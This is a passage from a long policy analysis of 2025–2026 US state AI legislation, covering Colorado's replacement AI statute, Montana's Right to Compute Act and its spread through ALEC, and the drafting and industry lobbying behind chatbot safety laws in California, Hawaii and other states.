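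Weiser and xAI jointly asked for a pause, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) granted it. The order stops him from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. It covers both the old law and any replacement passed that session.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm note, lists the lawsuit among the reasons for the rewrite. But xAI sued more than three weeks after the group had published its proposal, which limits how far the suit can explain the rewrite. The suit may still have affected what happened next. Until then, consumer groups had one strong bargaining advantage, because the strict law would take effect on 30 June if the legislature did nothing. The pause removed much of that advantage a week before the new bill's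 first hearing.

### From the proposal to the statute

Rodriguez sponsored the bill, SB 26-189, which had its first hearing on 5 May. It passed by near-unanimous votes, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature adopted the group's proposal "nearly verbatim".

For most of the text that is fair. The proposal, as Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) quotes it, defines automated decision-making technology in almost the same words as the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), except that "personal information" became "personal data". The notices, the 30-day deadline for explaining an adverse decision and the three years of record-keeping are also the same. Several changes to liability and enforcement were more than cosmetic:

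- The proposal gave companies 90 days to correct a violation after a warning. The statute gives them 60, ends this right in 2030 and lets the attorney general skip the warning for knowing or repeated violations.
- The proposal let the attorney general seek a court order against future violations even after a company had corrected the first one. The statute's section on corrections does not include this power.
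- The proposal left contracts between developers and deployers alone, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The statute voids clauses that make one side pay for the other's own discrimination.
- Under the proposal, a developer had duties if it could reasonably expect customers to use its system for consequential decisions. Under the statute, it must have intended, marketed or contracted for that use, or have learned that a customer is using the system that way in line with its intended purpose.

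The ban on these clauses matters most to companies like Workday, which could otherwise ask employers to cover the cost of discrimination claims against them. The narrower trigger for developers' duties helps the same companies. The legislature therefore made one change that works against these companies and one that favors them, and anyone who relied on the description "nearly verbatim" would miss both.

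### The two laws side by side

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None; older discrimination laws still apply | Developers and deployers |
| Impact assessments | Deployers, every year | None | Deployers |
| Risk programme | Deployers must maintain one | None | Deployers |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the consumer, with the system's purpose | Notice that the deployer uses such a system; a prominent public posting or link is enough | Deployers, slightly |
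| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and the AI's part in them | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the AI's role; more detail on request | Mostly deployers |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | By a trained person with power to overturn, where "commercially reasonable" | Mixed |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; companies report discrimination to him | Attorney general only; no reports, and 60 days to correct violations until 2030 | Developers and deployers |

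Under the 2026 law, the applicant whom the software ranks 250th out of 400 is told that the employer uses a ranking tool, and within 30 days of her rejection she gets a description of the tool's role in it. She can then correct wrong data about her, though not the score itself, and ask for a person to review the decision. Workday's model bill would have denied most of these rights to anyone whose employer could say that a recruiter made the decision. But she sees only her own file. Someone would have to compare the age groups to find out whether the tool ranks applicants over 40 lower than younger ones, and the 2026 law no longer requires anyone to do so. This is the most serious loss for consumers, because discrimination by software is usually a pattern across many decisions.

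Human review has a similar weakness. Companies and schools had warned that the old right of appeal would tie up their staff, so the law now requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The more applicants a tool rejects, the easier it becomes for an employer to argue that reviewing them all would cost too much. In return, the statute clearly defines what a review involves. When an employer does offer one, the reviewer must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output.

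Lawyers disagree about whether the 2026 law covers more tools or fewer. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Mayer Brown considers this a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor", while Goodwin says it may be lower, since a factor now needs only to be more than trivial. Goodwin leaves out the second half of the definition, which requires that the output also affect the outcome. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the output could alter the outcome. A recruiter who reads all 400 files alongside their scores, and says she would have chosen the same ten people anyway, was using a covered tool under the old test but might not be under the new one. Mayer Brown therefore has the better argument, but the recruiter's claim will be hard to sustain because the statute lists ranking and scoring as examples of affecting an outcome.

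The law also treats industries differently. Hospitals and other health care organisations subject to federal privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except in hiring, if they give patients a general notice and make extra disclosures when they use a tool to decide who gets financial help. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Banks lost the exemption they had in 2024, according to Goodwin, but lenders can include the new notices in those that federal law already requires.

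The 2026 law allows a developer to be held liable for discrimination under Colorado law if a deployer used its system as the developer intended. A Colorado applicant suing under state law may not need to argue that the vendor was acting as the employers' agent, as Derek Mobley had to in his federal case against Workday. The court would divide fault between the employer and the vendor, so neither would automatically have to pay for the other's share.

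Public enforcement looks thin by comparison. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. Starting in January 2028, the department must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies it has allowed to correct their violations.

### Compromise or retreat

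Supporters of the first reading can point to who testified. At the hearing on 5 May, Robinson of the ACLU and Furman of the Chamber, whose organisations are often opponents, both backed the bill. Burrows called the text "much more surgical" than the old law, which he said had buried businesses in pointless reporting. Goodwin argues that the law is "far from a deregulatory measure". Its lawyers expect that companies which can no longer pass the cost of discrimination claims to someone else will test their systems anyway, to show that they were careful. Some surely will, but this pressure depends on people bringing lawsuits, and companies no longer have to produce the annual assessments that would have helped people find out they had a case.

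The list of requests that business groups presented in December 2024 supports the second reading. They asked for narrower definitions, and the 2026 law drops "algorithmic discrimination" altogether and replaces "substantial factor". They asked for a chance to correct violations, and the law allows 60 days. It removes the reports and routine disclosures to the attorney general. Their only main request that failed was to end consumers' appeals to companies, though the law limits those appeals to what is commercially reasonable. The law also abolishes the duty of care and the impact assessments, neither of which was among the list's key proposals. Weiser had suggested moving the assessments to developers, but the working group dropped them.

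Consumer advocates accepted this reluctantly. Axios reported that Rodriguez told his colleagues he was unhappy with the final version but considered it "a start". Another supporter voted yes "because some regulation is better than none", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*.

On paper, the law moved a long way towards industry, which had openly pushed for the change. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a charge of capture would still need to show that the change hurt the public. Consumers lost the 2024 text's main protection against discrimination that no individual can see. But the law in force in Colorado at the time contained none of that text's protections, so compared with it, consumers gained notices and a right to review. Nobody can say how much discrimination the assessments would have caught, or at what cost, because the legislature repealed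 them before any company had to write one. The case for capture is strongest on the assessments, because the attorney general had offered a way to keep them while sparing small deployers, and the group did not take it.

The dispute over which tools the law covers has moved to Attorney General Weiser. The statute lets him define "materially influence" through presumptions and examples, and requires him to consult consumer advocates, developers and deployers before he adopts any rules. He asked for public comments in June (Colorado Attorney General, 2026). The rules on explanations and human review are due by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and Weiser leaves office days later. The court's pause on enforcement could last beyond his term. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had until 11 June 2026 to file its new request, but the order can also be read as setting a deadline that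 runs from the adoption of the final rules. On that reading, Colorado's second AI law could take effect with nobody able to enforce it.

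## The Right to Compute Act, from Montana to ALEC and back to the states

In April 2025, while Colorado's legislators were still trying to amend their AI law, Montana enacted SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, which requires state agencies, counties and cities to have an exceptionally strong reason for limiting what people do with computers. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the conservative organisation whose task forces write model bills, adopted a nearly identical model that August. This reversed the usual order, in which the model bill comes before the law.

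Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced the bill on 24 January 2025. Two years earlier he had passed the country's first "right to mine" law, which protected Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, campaigned for the new bill. Barkley and Chinault, who promote such laws at the Abundance Institute, credit its passage to Frontier's policy director, Tanner Avery, and his team. Frontier clearly helped pass the bill, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

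*Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), a Montana Free Press tracker page, records a 50–0 vote in the Senate on 1 March and a 20–0 vote in a House committee on 21 March. A week later the full House passed the bill 61–38, with only three Democrats in favour. Its supporters Barkley and Chinault describe "broad bipartisan support", which fits the Senate vote but not the full House vote. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April.

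### How the shutdown duty disappeared

The first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), required operators of critical infrastructure facilities controlled wholly or partly by AI to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year. For example, a town whose water plant used AI to set the chlorine dose would have needed staff who could set it themselves and would have had to rehearse the changeover.

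The Montana Legislature's amended *Senate Bill No. 212* shows that Zolnikov himself requested the amendment, which replaced this duty with a requirement to write a risk management policy. The town could then satisfy the law by writing a policy, even if nobody there could run the plant by hand.

Two smaller edits before passage favoured governments. The first version allowed governments to restrict computing only for interests "in public health or safety", and legislators deleted those words, which left room for other reasons. They also struck "fee" from the list of government actions that the Act limits. After the signing, westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* still reported that the law required a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews, both of which had been removed from the bill.

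### The Act clause by clause

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression "embody" a right to own and use technological tools. Its operative clause requires government restrictions on the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

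Courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and mostly reserve it for fundamental rights such as free speech. The government must prove that its purpose is of the highest importance and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Under the ordinary test for economic regulation, a rational connection to a legitimate purpose is usually enough. The *AFP AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), in which the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity recommends the Act to other states, blurs the two tests. It describes the government's burden as proving a "legitimate interest", which would be much easier.

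The Act lists four compelling interests:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common law nuisances created by data centres

The list is open-ended, so a government can argue for others.

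"Computational resources" covers any tool, digital or analogue, that facilitates the processing, storage or use of information. Read literally, this includes a filing cabinet. But the operative clause refers to restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean either that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or that the strict test applies only to restrictions that do. On the second reading, a company would first have to prove an infringement under existing constitutional law, and the Act would add little. The findings support the first reading because they apply the test to "any restrictions".

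The risk policy is the only duty the Act places on private operators, and it is light. Montana law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure, including power plants and water systems. The duty applies only if a "critical" AI system at least partly controls the facility, and a system is critical only if it makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 law used the last two phrases for decisions such as hiring and lending. Montana's Act doesn't define "consequential decision". Setting a water system's chlorine dose would not count in Colorado's sense, though a Montana court could well read the phrase more broadly.

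A covered operator must write a "reasonable" policy after deploying the system and consider outside guidance, such as the federal government's AI risk framework. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require the operator to follow the policy or show it to anyone. It names no penalty or enforcing official. The right to compute has no enforcement clause either, so anyone invoking it must rely on the ordinary ways of challenging a rule in court.

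### A county tries to limit data centres

Suppose a Montana county bans new data centres for two years after residents complain about a proposed one, and the developer sues under the Act. The county is a government entity, its ordinance is a government action, and data-processing infrastructure is a computational resource. But the county could argue that it is regulating land, and that the developer doesn't yet own any computers there whose use the ban could restrict. It could also argue that ordinary zoning has never infringed a fundamental right. If a court accepts either argument, the developer loses this claim.

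If the court rejects both, the county has to justify the ban. Its residents might fear noise from the cooling fans and higher electricity bills. Noise that seriously disturbs the neighbours is a common law nuisance, a wrong they could sue over without any statute, so the county can point to an interest on the Act's list. Higher bills are harder to use as a justification because they aren't a nuisance in the usual sense, and the county would have to persuade the court that keeping them down is an interest "of the highest order".

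Even noise probably wouldn't justify the ban, because the county could protect the neighbours with a decibel limit at the edge of the site and still let the developer build. Charging the developer for road repairs would be easier to defend, since legislators removed fees from the Act. The developer could still argue that a fee attached to a permit is a "condition", which the Act covers.

### Whom a statutory right binds

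The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) is in a chapter of the state code on agency actions that affect private property. As a state statute, it outranks local ordinances and agency rules, so a Montana court can refuse to apply any that fail its test.

The Act is an ordinary statute, so it cannot bind future legislatures, even though its definitions include "any law" and any branch of state government. If Montana passed a licensing law for AI developers in 2027, courts would normally apply the newer and more specific law. Legislators could also repeal the Act or add licensing to its list of compelling interests. A developer could still argue that the constitution itself protects computing, and the Act's finding would support that argument, but judges decide what the constitution means and need not accept the legislature's view.

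Zolnikov seems to have expected later legislation. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said in an interview reported in Kiowa County Press' *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. Legislators elsewhere have been clearer about whom the right should bind. Ohio's bill exempts the state legislature, while a New Hampshire proposal would have bound the legislature too by amending the state constitution.

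### How ALEC makes a model bill

ALEC has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, over a quarter of the national total. They pay $200 for two years, according to ALEC's *Membership*, which also lists nearly 300 corporate and foundation members. ALEC's *Private Sector Membership* listed three levels of annual company dues in 2024, of $7,000, $12,000 and $25,000. A company at the top level pays as much each year as 250 legislators. Companies at every level can join any task force.

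ALEC emphasises the legislators' role. Its *Position Statements* (2013), which it updated in October 2026, set out a procedure in which only elected officials can introduce a proposal, a task force debates and votes on it, and a board made up entirely of legislators gives final approval. Each model expires after ten years unless members renew it. ALEC publishes the models it adopts.

This account leaves out the companies' vote on model bills. A proposal must win separate majorities among a task force's private members and its legislators, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site on advocacy groups. ALEC's *Telecommunications and Information Technology Task Force Meeting Minutes* (2010) record one model bill passing both the "private and public sector" without opposition. Private members can therefore block a model bill that every legislator on the task force supports, and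 vice versa, though a model bill becomes law only if a legislature enacts it.

Private members can also write the text. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) states that the alliance, an advocacy group, drafted the AI tax model that ALEC members adopted in July 2025. A legislator presumably sponsored it, as the rules require, but a sponsor need not have written the text. SourceWatch's *ALEC Boards and Task Forces*, written by ALEC's critics, asserts that corporations fund almost all of ALEC's operations. The dues lend that claim some support, though foundations and individuals also give money.

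### The seven policies in ALEC's toolkit

*State AI Policy Toolkit*, a guide for legislators by ALEC's policy director, Morabito (2026), collects the group's model AI policies, starting with the Right to Compute Act.

| Model policy | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | Require strict justification for limits on computing |
| AI Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Bar taxes that single out AI, including taxes on computing power |
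| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Confirm that existing discrimination law applies when someone uses AI |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | Extend laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images |
| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | Extend laws on intimate images to deepfakes |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Create an advisory AI office that can grant companies temporary relief from rules |
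| Resolution on free market solutions | Endorse the use of existing law and oppose outright bans on AI |

Only the two deepfake models would add new prohibitions on private conduct. The others limit regulation, restate existing law or set up an advisory body. The ACLU and Brown researchers traced the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in four state bills. The anti-discrimination model is a direct alternative to Colorado's 2024 law, and Morabito's guide gives as an example a bill that failed in Colorado's August 2025 special session.

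At its 2026 annual meeting, ALEC approved 74 policies, including a statement of principles opposing outright bans and moratoria on data centres, such as the county's two-year ban. Under the same principles, large data centres should pay the costs they impose on the electricity grid, which would address the residents' complaint about bills without relying on the county.

### What ALEC copied and what it left out

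ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* reproduces the preamble, operative clause and four compelling interests of Montana's law almost word for word, with blanks for the state's name and constitutional articles. The model also keeps a reference to "sections 1 through 7", although it has nine sections. The toolkit's description of Montana's law as having "helped inspire" the model understates this borrowing.

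The main difference is that ALEC dropped the risk policy for critical infrastructure. The model still lists making sure such a facility develops a risk policy as the first compelling interest, so a state that adopts the model may impose the duty by another law, but the model itself does not. The requirement began as a tested off-switch, became a written policy in Montana, and then became optional in ALEC's version. Barkley and Chinault defend right-to-compute laws partly by arguing that the leading examples combine the right with safeguards for infrastructure, but ALEC's model does not.

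The idea also spread through channels other than ALEC. New Hampshire's constitutional amendment dates from 14 January 2025, ten days before Zolnikov introduced his bill, and Ohio's bill dates from 7 July, the week before ALEC's annual meeting. A misprint in the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as the committee amended it, shows that some of its text came from Montana's Act. Both cite International Organization for Standardization standard "4200" instead of 42001, while ALEC's model cites no standard. A search that matched bills only against ALEC's model would attribute Montana's text to ALEC.

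State think tanks also promoted the bills, much as Frontier had done in Montana. The Buckeye Institute testified for Ohio's bill, and the Palmetto Promise Institute advocated South Carolina's.

### What happened in the other states

| State and proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2342 | Signed in April 2025; stops local governments from restricting an individual's computing at home |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | House killed it by voice vote, 7 January 2026 |
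| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Committee 15–0; House voice vote, 11 March 2026; Senate sent it to interim study, 14 May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 392 | Committee approved an amended version, 10 June 2026; no House floor vote |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | Introduced; no floor vote in Barkley and Chinault's 2026 survey |
| Idaho | Failed in committee |
| South Dakota | Legislators considered a bill; no enactment reported |

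New Hampshire came closer than any other state to copying Montana. The House rejected CACR 6, the constitutional amendment, in January 2026 (LegiScan). By then supporters had introduced HB 1124, which proposed an ordinary statute. Jake Morabito of ALEC told a House committee that the bill built on ALEC's model (Morabito, *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also testified for the bill (NetChoice, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). The committee approved it 15–0 and the House passed it by voice vote (FastDemocracy, *relative to the right to compute*).

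On the day of the Senate hearing, ALEC's lobbying affiliate urged senators to make New Hampshire the second state with a right-to-compute law. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) said the House had approved the bill unanimously, but the House used a voice vote, which produces no count. The Senate sent the bill to interim study three weeks after the hearing, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC's support was evidently not enough, even though Republicans held majorities in both chambers.

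Ohio's bill drew many supporters over five hearings. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists the state Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance among them. The only registered opponent was the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists the committee's approval as the last action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends this month.

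The Ohio bill would restrict the county in the example more than Montana's Act would. It recognises "remediating public nuisances" as a compelling interest, while Montana's Act also covers preventing nuisances and includes private ones. Fans that disturb two farmhouses might be only a private nuisance. Ohio's bill would also stop local governments from maintaining existing restrictions.

### A check on needless rules or a shield for data centres

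Supporters argue that governments are starting to require permission for ordinary computing, and that regulators should have to explain why. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run an AI system on its home server, and a start-up that can't release software until it clears a vague licensing process. Fraud and discrimination would remain illegal, because the right covers only lawful uses. Morabito adds that the listed exceptions keep the Act from being a "blank check" for technology companies.

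The argument has some force against local and agency rules, which can appear with little public debate. It is much weaker against the laws that supporters complain about most. Barkley and Chinault's examples are California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models, and Colorado's AI law. They say a right to compute would give Coloradans a "defense" against the latter. Both measures came from state legislatures, and a statutory right to compute would give little protection against a later statute. Ohio's version would give none. Such a right might still make legislators hesitate, but stronger protection would require a constitutional amendment, and New Hampshire's House rejected one.

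Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' warning that the main beneficiaries could be large corporations, because the laws limit what states and local governments can do about AI projects. Google and Microsoft have withdrawn some data centre proposals in Wisconsin and Indiana after local opposition. A right to compute would give such companies a legal argument to use at local meetings about their proposals, and they can afford to litigate it, while a family with a home server probably can't.

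The exception for nuisances covers noise, but the complaints also include electricity prices and strain on the grid. State legislators could still deal with those, because HB 392 exempts the legislature. GovTech's *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State's First Data Center Rules* (2026) describes a bill that would set water-use standards and make data centres pay their own connection costs. It was up for a vote in the same week that the committee approved HB 392. But a county that wanted a stricter water limit than the state's would have to pass the strict test. In practice, this would move decisions about data centres from county commissions to the state capital, where the companies' trade associations already have lobbyists.

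Arizona's law protects individuals computing at home without limiting local control of industrial sites. Montana's Act and ALEC's model make no such distinction, and they mention data centres only as a source of nuisances. If the aim were mainly to protect families and hobbyists, Arizona's narrower text would have been enough.

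## Rival templates for chatbot safety laws

Right-to-compute laws spread slowly, but twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026. Many of these laws cover "companion chatbots", which hold human-like conversations and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Legislators focused almost entirely on children.

Lawsuits by parents made the bills urgent. Governing's *California Lawmakers Aim to Protect Kids From AI Chatbots* describes two cases. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to AI characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian say ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them about his distress. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. By early spring, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot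 Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53 per cent introduced by Democrats and 46 per cent by Republicans. Legislators in short sessions needed text quickly, and companies and consumer groups both had drafts to offer.

### How California's SB 243 narrowed

California state senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 was the starting point for much of the later chatbot legislation. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to remind minors of this every three hours. Companies must have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People can sue over violations.

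Padilla's original bill was stricter. Amendments removed a requirement for independent checks on companies' compliance and added exemptions for chatbots in video games and for some voice-activated assistants. The American Academy of Pediatrics and several online safety groups withdrew their support. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained of "industry-led changes". At least one change that the industry welcomed probably helped users too. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still opposed the amended bill but praised it for having chatbots refer users in distress to a helpline instead of simply cutting off the conversation.

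Tech Oversight's California branch moved its support to a stricter bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have required companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves, use drugs or break the law, and from flattering them at the expense of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act.

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the new law with the bill he had wanted and called it "basically a Nothing Burger". Padilla replied to such criticism that California had previously had no rules on these chatbots. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* also reports Tech Oversight's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the two bills and related measures in the first half of the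 session.

### Oregon's law and six similar bills

Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546 in early March 2026. It lets users sue for statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a person can claim without proving the size of a loss, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. That month Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared it with bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. The six had much the same structure as Oregon's law, but they differed from it in ways that favoured companies:

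- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service.
- They limited lawsuits by users, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- They applied the rules for children only in narrowly defined circumstances. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only account holders who were minors.

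Most of these bills became law. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists Colorado's HB 1263, Georgia's SB 540, Hawaii's SB 3001 and Idaho's SB 1297 as signed. Nebraska's LB 1185 stalled in committee, but the state enacted chatbot rules through another bill, LB 525. Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither the company nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project called the bills part of a familiar "playbook" in which lobbyists supply full bill text and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that he had not seen any model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with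 legislators.

Some of the similarity has an innocent explanation. Hawaii's senators introduced their bill on 23 January, weeks before Oregon passed its law, so they can't have copied the Oregon statute. But both states could draw on California's SB 243, which had been public since 2025. For example, the Hawaii bill's list of what companies must report each year follows California's almost word for word.

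The six bills share clauses that are absent from Oregon's text and did not come from SB 243. Several of the bills regulate a "conversational artificial intelligence service", a term that California's law does not use, and then exempt features of other software. Shared departures from a public text are better evidence of copying than shared passages from it. The misprinted standard number was similar evidence that Ohio's right-to-compute bill drew on Montana's. The shared clauses suggest that the six bills had a common draft or copied one another. Comparing the wording cannot settle whether Google supplied any common draft, a question NPR investigated in September 2026.

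### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Google's influence on the later drafts is easier to trace, at least in Hawaii, where the legislature publishes successive versions of a bill along with the testimony on it. The first version, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contradicted itself in two places. It covered any chatbot "integrated into" another platform, but exempted any chatbot that was a feature of non-chatbot software. It also made violations an unfair or deceptive business practice, which Hawaii's consumer law normally lets consumers sue over, but ruled out private lawsuits. The sponsors, or someone helping them, may have started from an industry-friendly template and added stricter wording without removing the clauses it contradicted.

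On 10 February Nahelani Parsons testified for Google in support of the bill and attached a list of amendments. Her testimony is in the same set of submissions as the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The Hawaii State Legislature's next draft adopted most of her requests, but the final text left some of them out.

| Google's request, 10 February | Next Senate draft | Final Act |
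|---|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours instead of every hour | Adopted | Hourly again |
| Drop the duty to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Adopted | Duty still absent |
| Drop warnings that the service may not suit minors and that the operator has a duty of care | Adopted | Warnings still absent |
| Cover only people with an account or profile | Adopted | Kept |
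| Remove the wording on chatbots integrated into other services | Adopted | Whole definition replaced |
| Remove the clause on unfair business practices | Refused | Clause kept, private lawsuits still barred |
| Allow a year before the law takes effect | Start set for July 2027 | Took effect on approval |

Several of Google's requests match the next draft line by line, and the committees had Google's list when they rewrote the bill. This is stronger evidence of influence than the resemblance between bills in different states. Still, Google may not have caused every change it asked for, since others could have made the same requests privately.

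With the prevention protocol requirement removed, the Act does not expressly require companies to have protocols against responses that promote suicide, yet they must report on those protocols each year. They must also refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. Google had argued that the removed requirement duplicated this referral rule and was not technically feasible.

One change that weakened the bill came from the state attorney general's office, not Google. The first draft required companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be sentient, simulating emotional dependence or making romantic innuendos to minors. Google praised the bill in its testimony for addressing "romantic or sentient personas". The attorney general's office recommended deleting those limits because it feared courts would find them vague or contrary to free speech, and the Senate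 committees agreed.

This loss worried the Young People's Alliance most. Its co-founder, Mick Tobin, opposed the bill on 18 March in testimony published with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). He pointed out that a chatbot could still call itself a child's boyfriend or girlfriend, or ask where the child had been the day before. He wanted the committee to adopt the text of a stricter bill, HB 1782. According to the conference report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), negotiators from the two chambers deleted limits on certain "representations or engagement techniques" in the last round of changes and added a narrower rule that a chatbot must not discourage a minor from ending the conversation.

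Google submitted more text on 4 March, which is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The Senate draft now barred companies from using minors' personal data for targeted advertising, which the consumer protection office had not mentioned when it asked for limits on data collection. Google proposed defining targeted advertising as advertising that a company chose using data from the user's activity on unaffiliated websites or apps, excluding advertising based on activity within the company's own services. Under that definition, a company that runs a search engine, a video site and a chatbot could have used a child's activity on one to choose advertisements on another, while a company with only a chatbot would have gained much less.

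The definition soon became irrelevant because the final Act contains no limits on data use. The trade groups TechNet and NetChoice had argued that rules on data belonged in a general privacy law.

### A 13-year-old on a search page

Suppose a 13-year-old opens a search page without signing in and starts talking to its built-in assistant. She asks for homework help, mentions she is in eighth grade, and later writes that she feels hopeless. The rival drafts disagreed about the clauses that determine whether a law protects her.

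| Text | Assistant built into another service | Who can enforce | Rules for minors apply if the company... | Is she covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, first draft | Included by one clause, exempted by another | State officials | knows or is reasonably certain | Unclear |
| Hawaii, next Senate draft | Exempt | State officials | knows or is reasonably certain | No |
| Hawaii, final Act | Covered only if it acts as a companion | State officials | knows or is reasonably certain | No |
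| California SB 243 | Covered only if it can act as a companion | State officials and users | knows | Doubtful |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Covered | State and local officials and users | knows or should know | Yes |

The final Hawaii Act excludes her because she has no account and so is not a "user". The assistant is probably not an "AI companion" either, which the Act defines as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three. The definition closely follows New York's 2025 law, which the Future of Privacy Forum identifies as the model for definitions based on a chatbot's behaviour.

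Parsons told the Hawaii committees that the bill's requirements "can only be met" if users are logged in. That is true of some requirements, since a company can hardly give parents control over a child's settings if it can't identify the child. But a company can show every visitor to a search page a notice that the assistant is a machine, and show a crisis line number to anyone who mentions suicide. Google testified that it refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services whatever their age. The legislature could have kept those two duties for guests and limited the others to people with accounts.

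Google had a better argument for exempting built-in systems such as the AI that suggests places in Google Maps or summarises long documents in Google Docs, where a reminder to take a break would make little sense. But the bill applied only to services that "primarily" simulate human conversation, which arguably excluded both tools already. Because the exemption depended on whether a chatbot was built into another product, it could also cover a general assistant that a child can talk to for hours.

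Jai Jaisimha, a former technology executive who co-founded the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, told the House committee that Google Gemini and Meta AI would be exempt. He overstated the exemption, which would not have covered Gemini's own app, so Gemini would have had to follow the rules there even though it was exempt elsewhere.

Her remark about eighth grade matters only if the law covers her. Under a "reasonable certainty" test, a company could argue that adults also talk about school, or that one sentence proves little. Tobin argued that an operator that never asks for ages and ignores the signs could plausibly claim it was never certain. He proposed "should reasonably know" instead, which would make a company responsible for what it could have inferred from its own records.

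Chamber of Progress objected from the other side. Bagchi argued that even Hawaii's test could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people behave, because "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". Hawaii's legislators took this concern seriously and wrote into the Act's findings that the state should avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents. The objection is strongest for visitors like this girl, because to learn that she is 13, the search company would have to check the age of everyone who uses the page, including adults who would rather not give their names.

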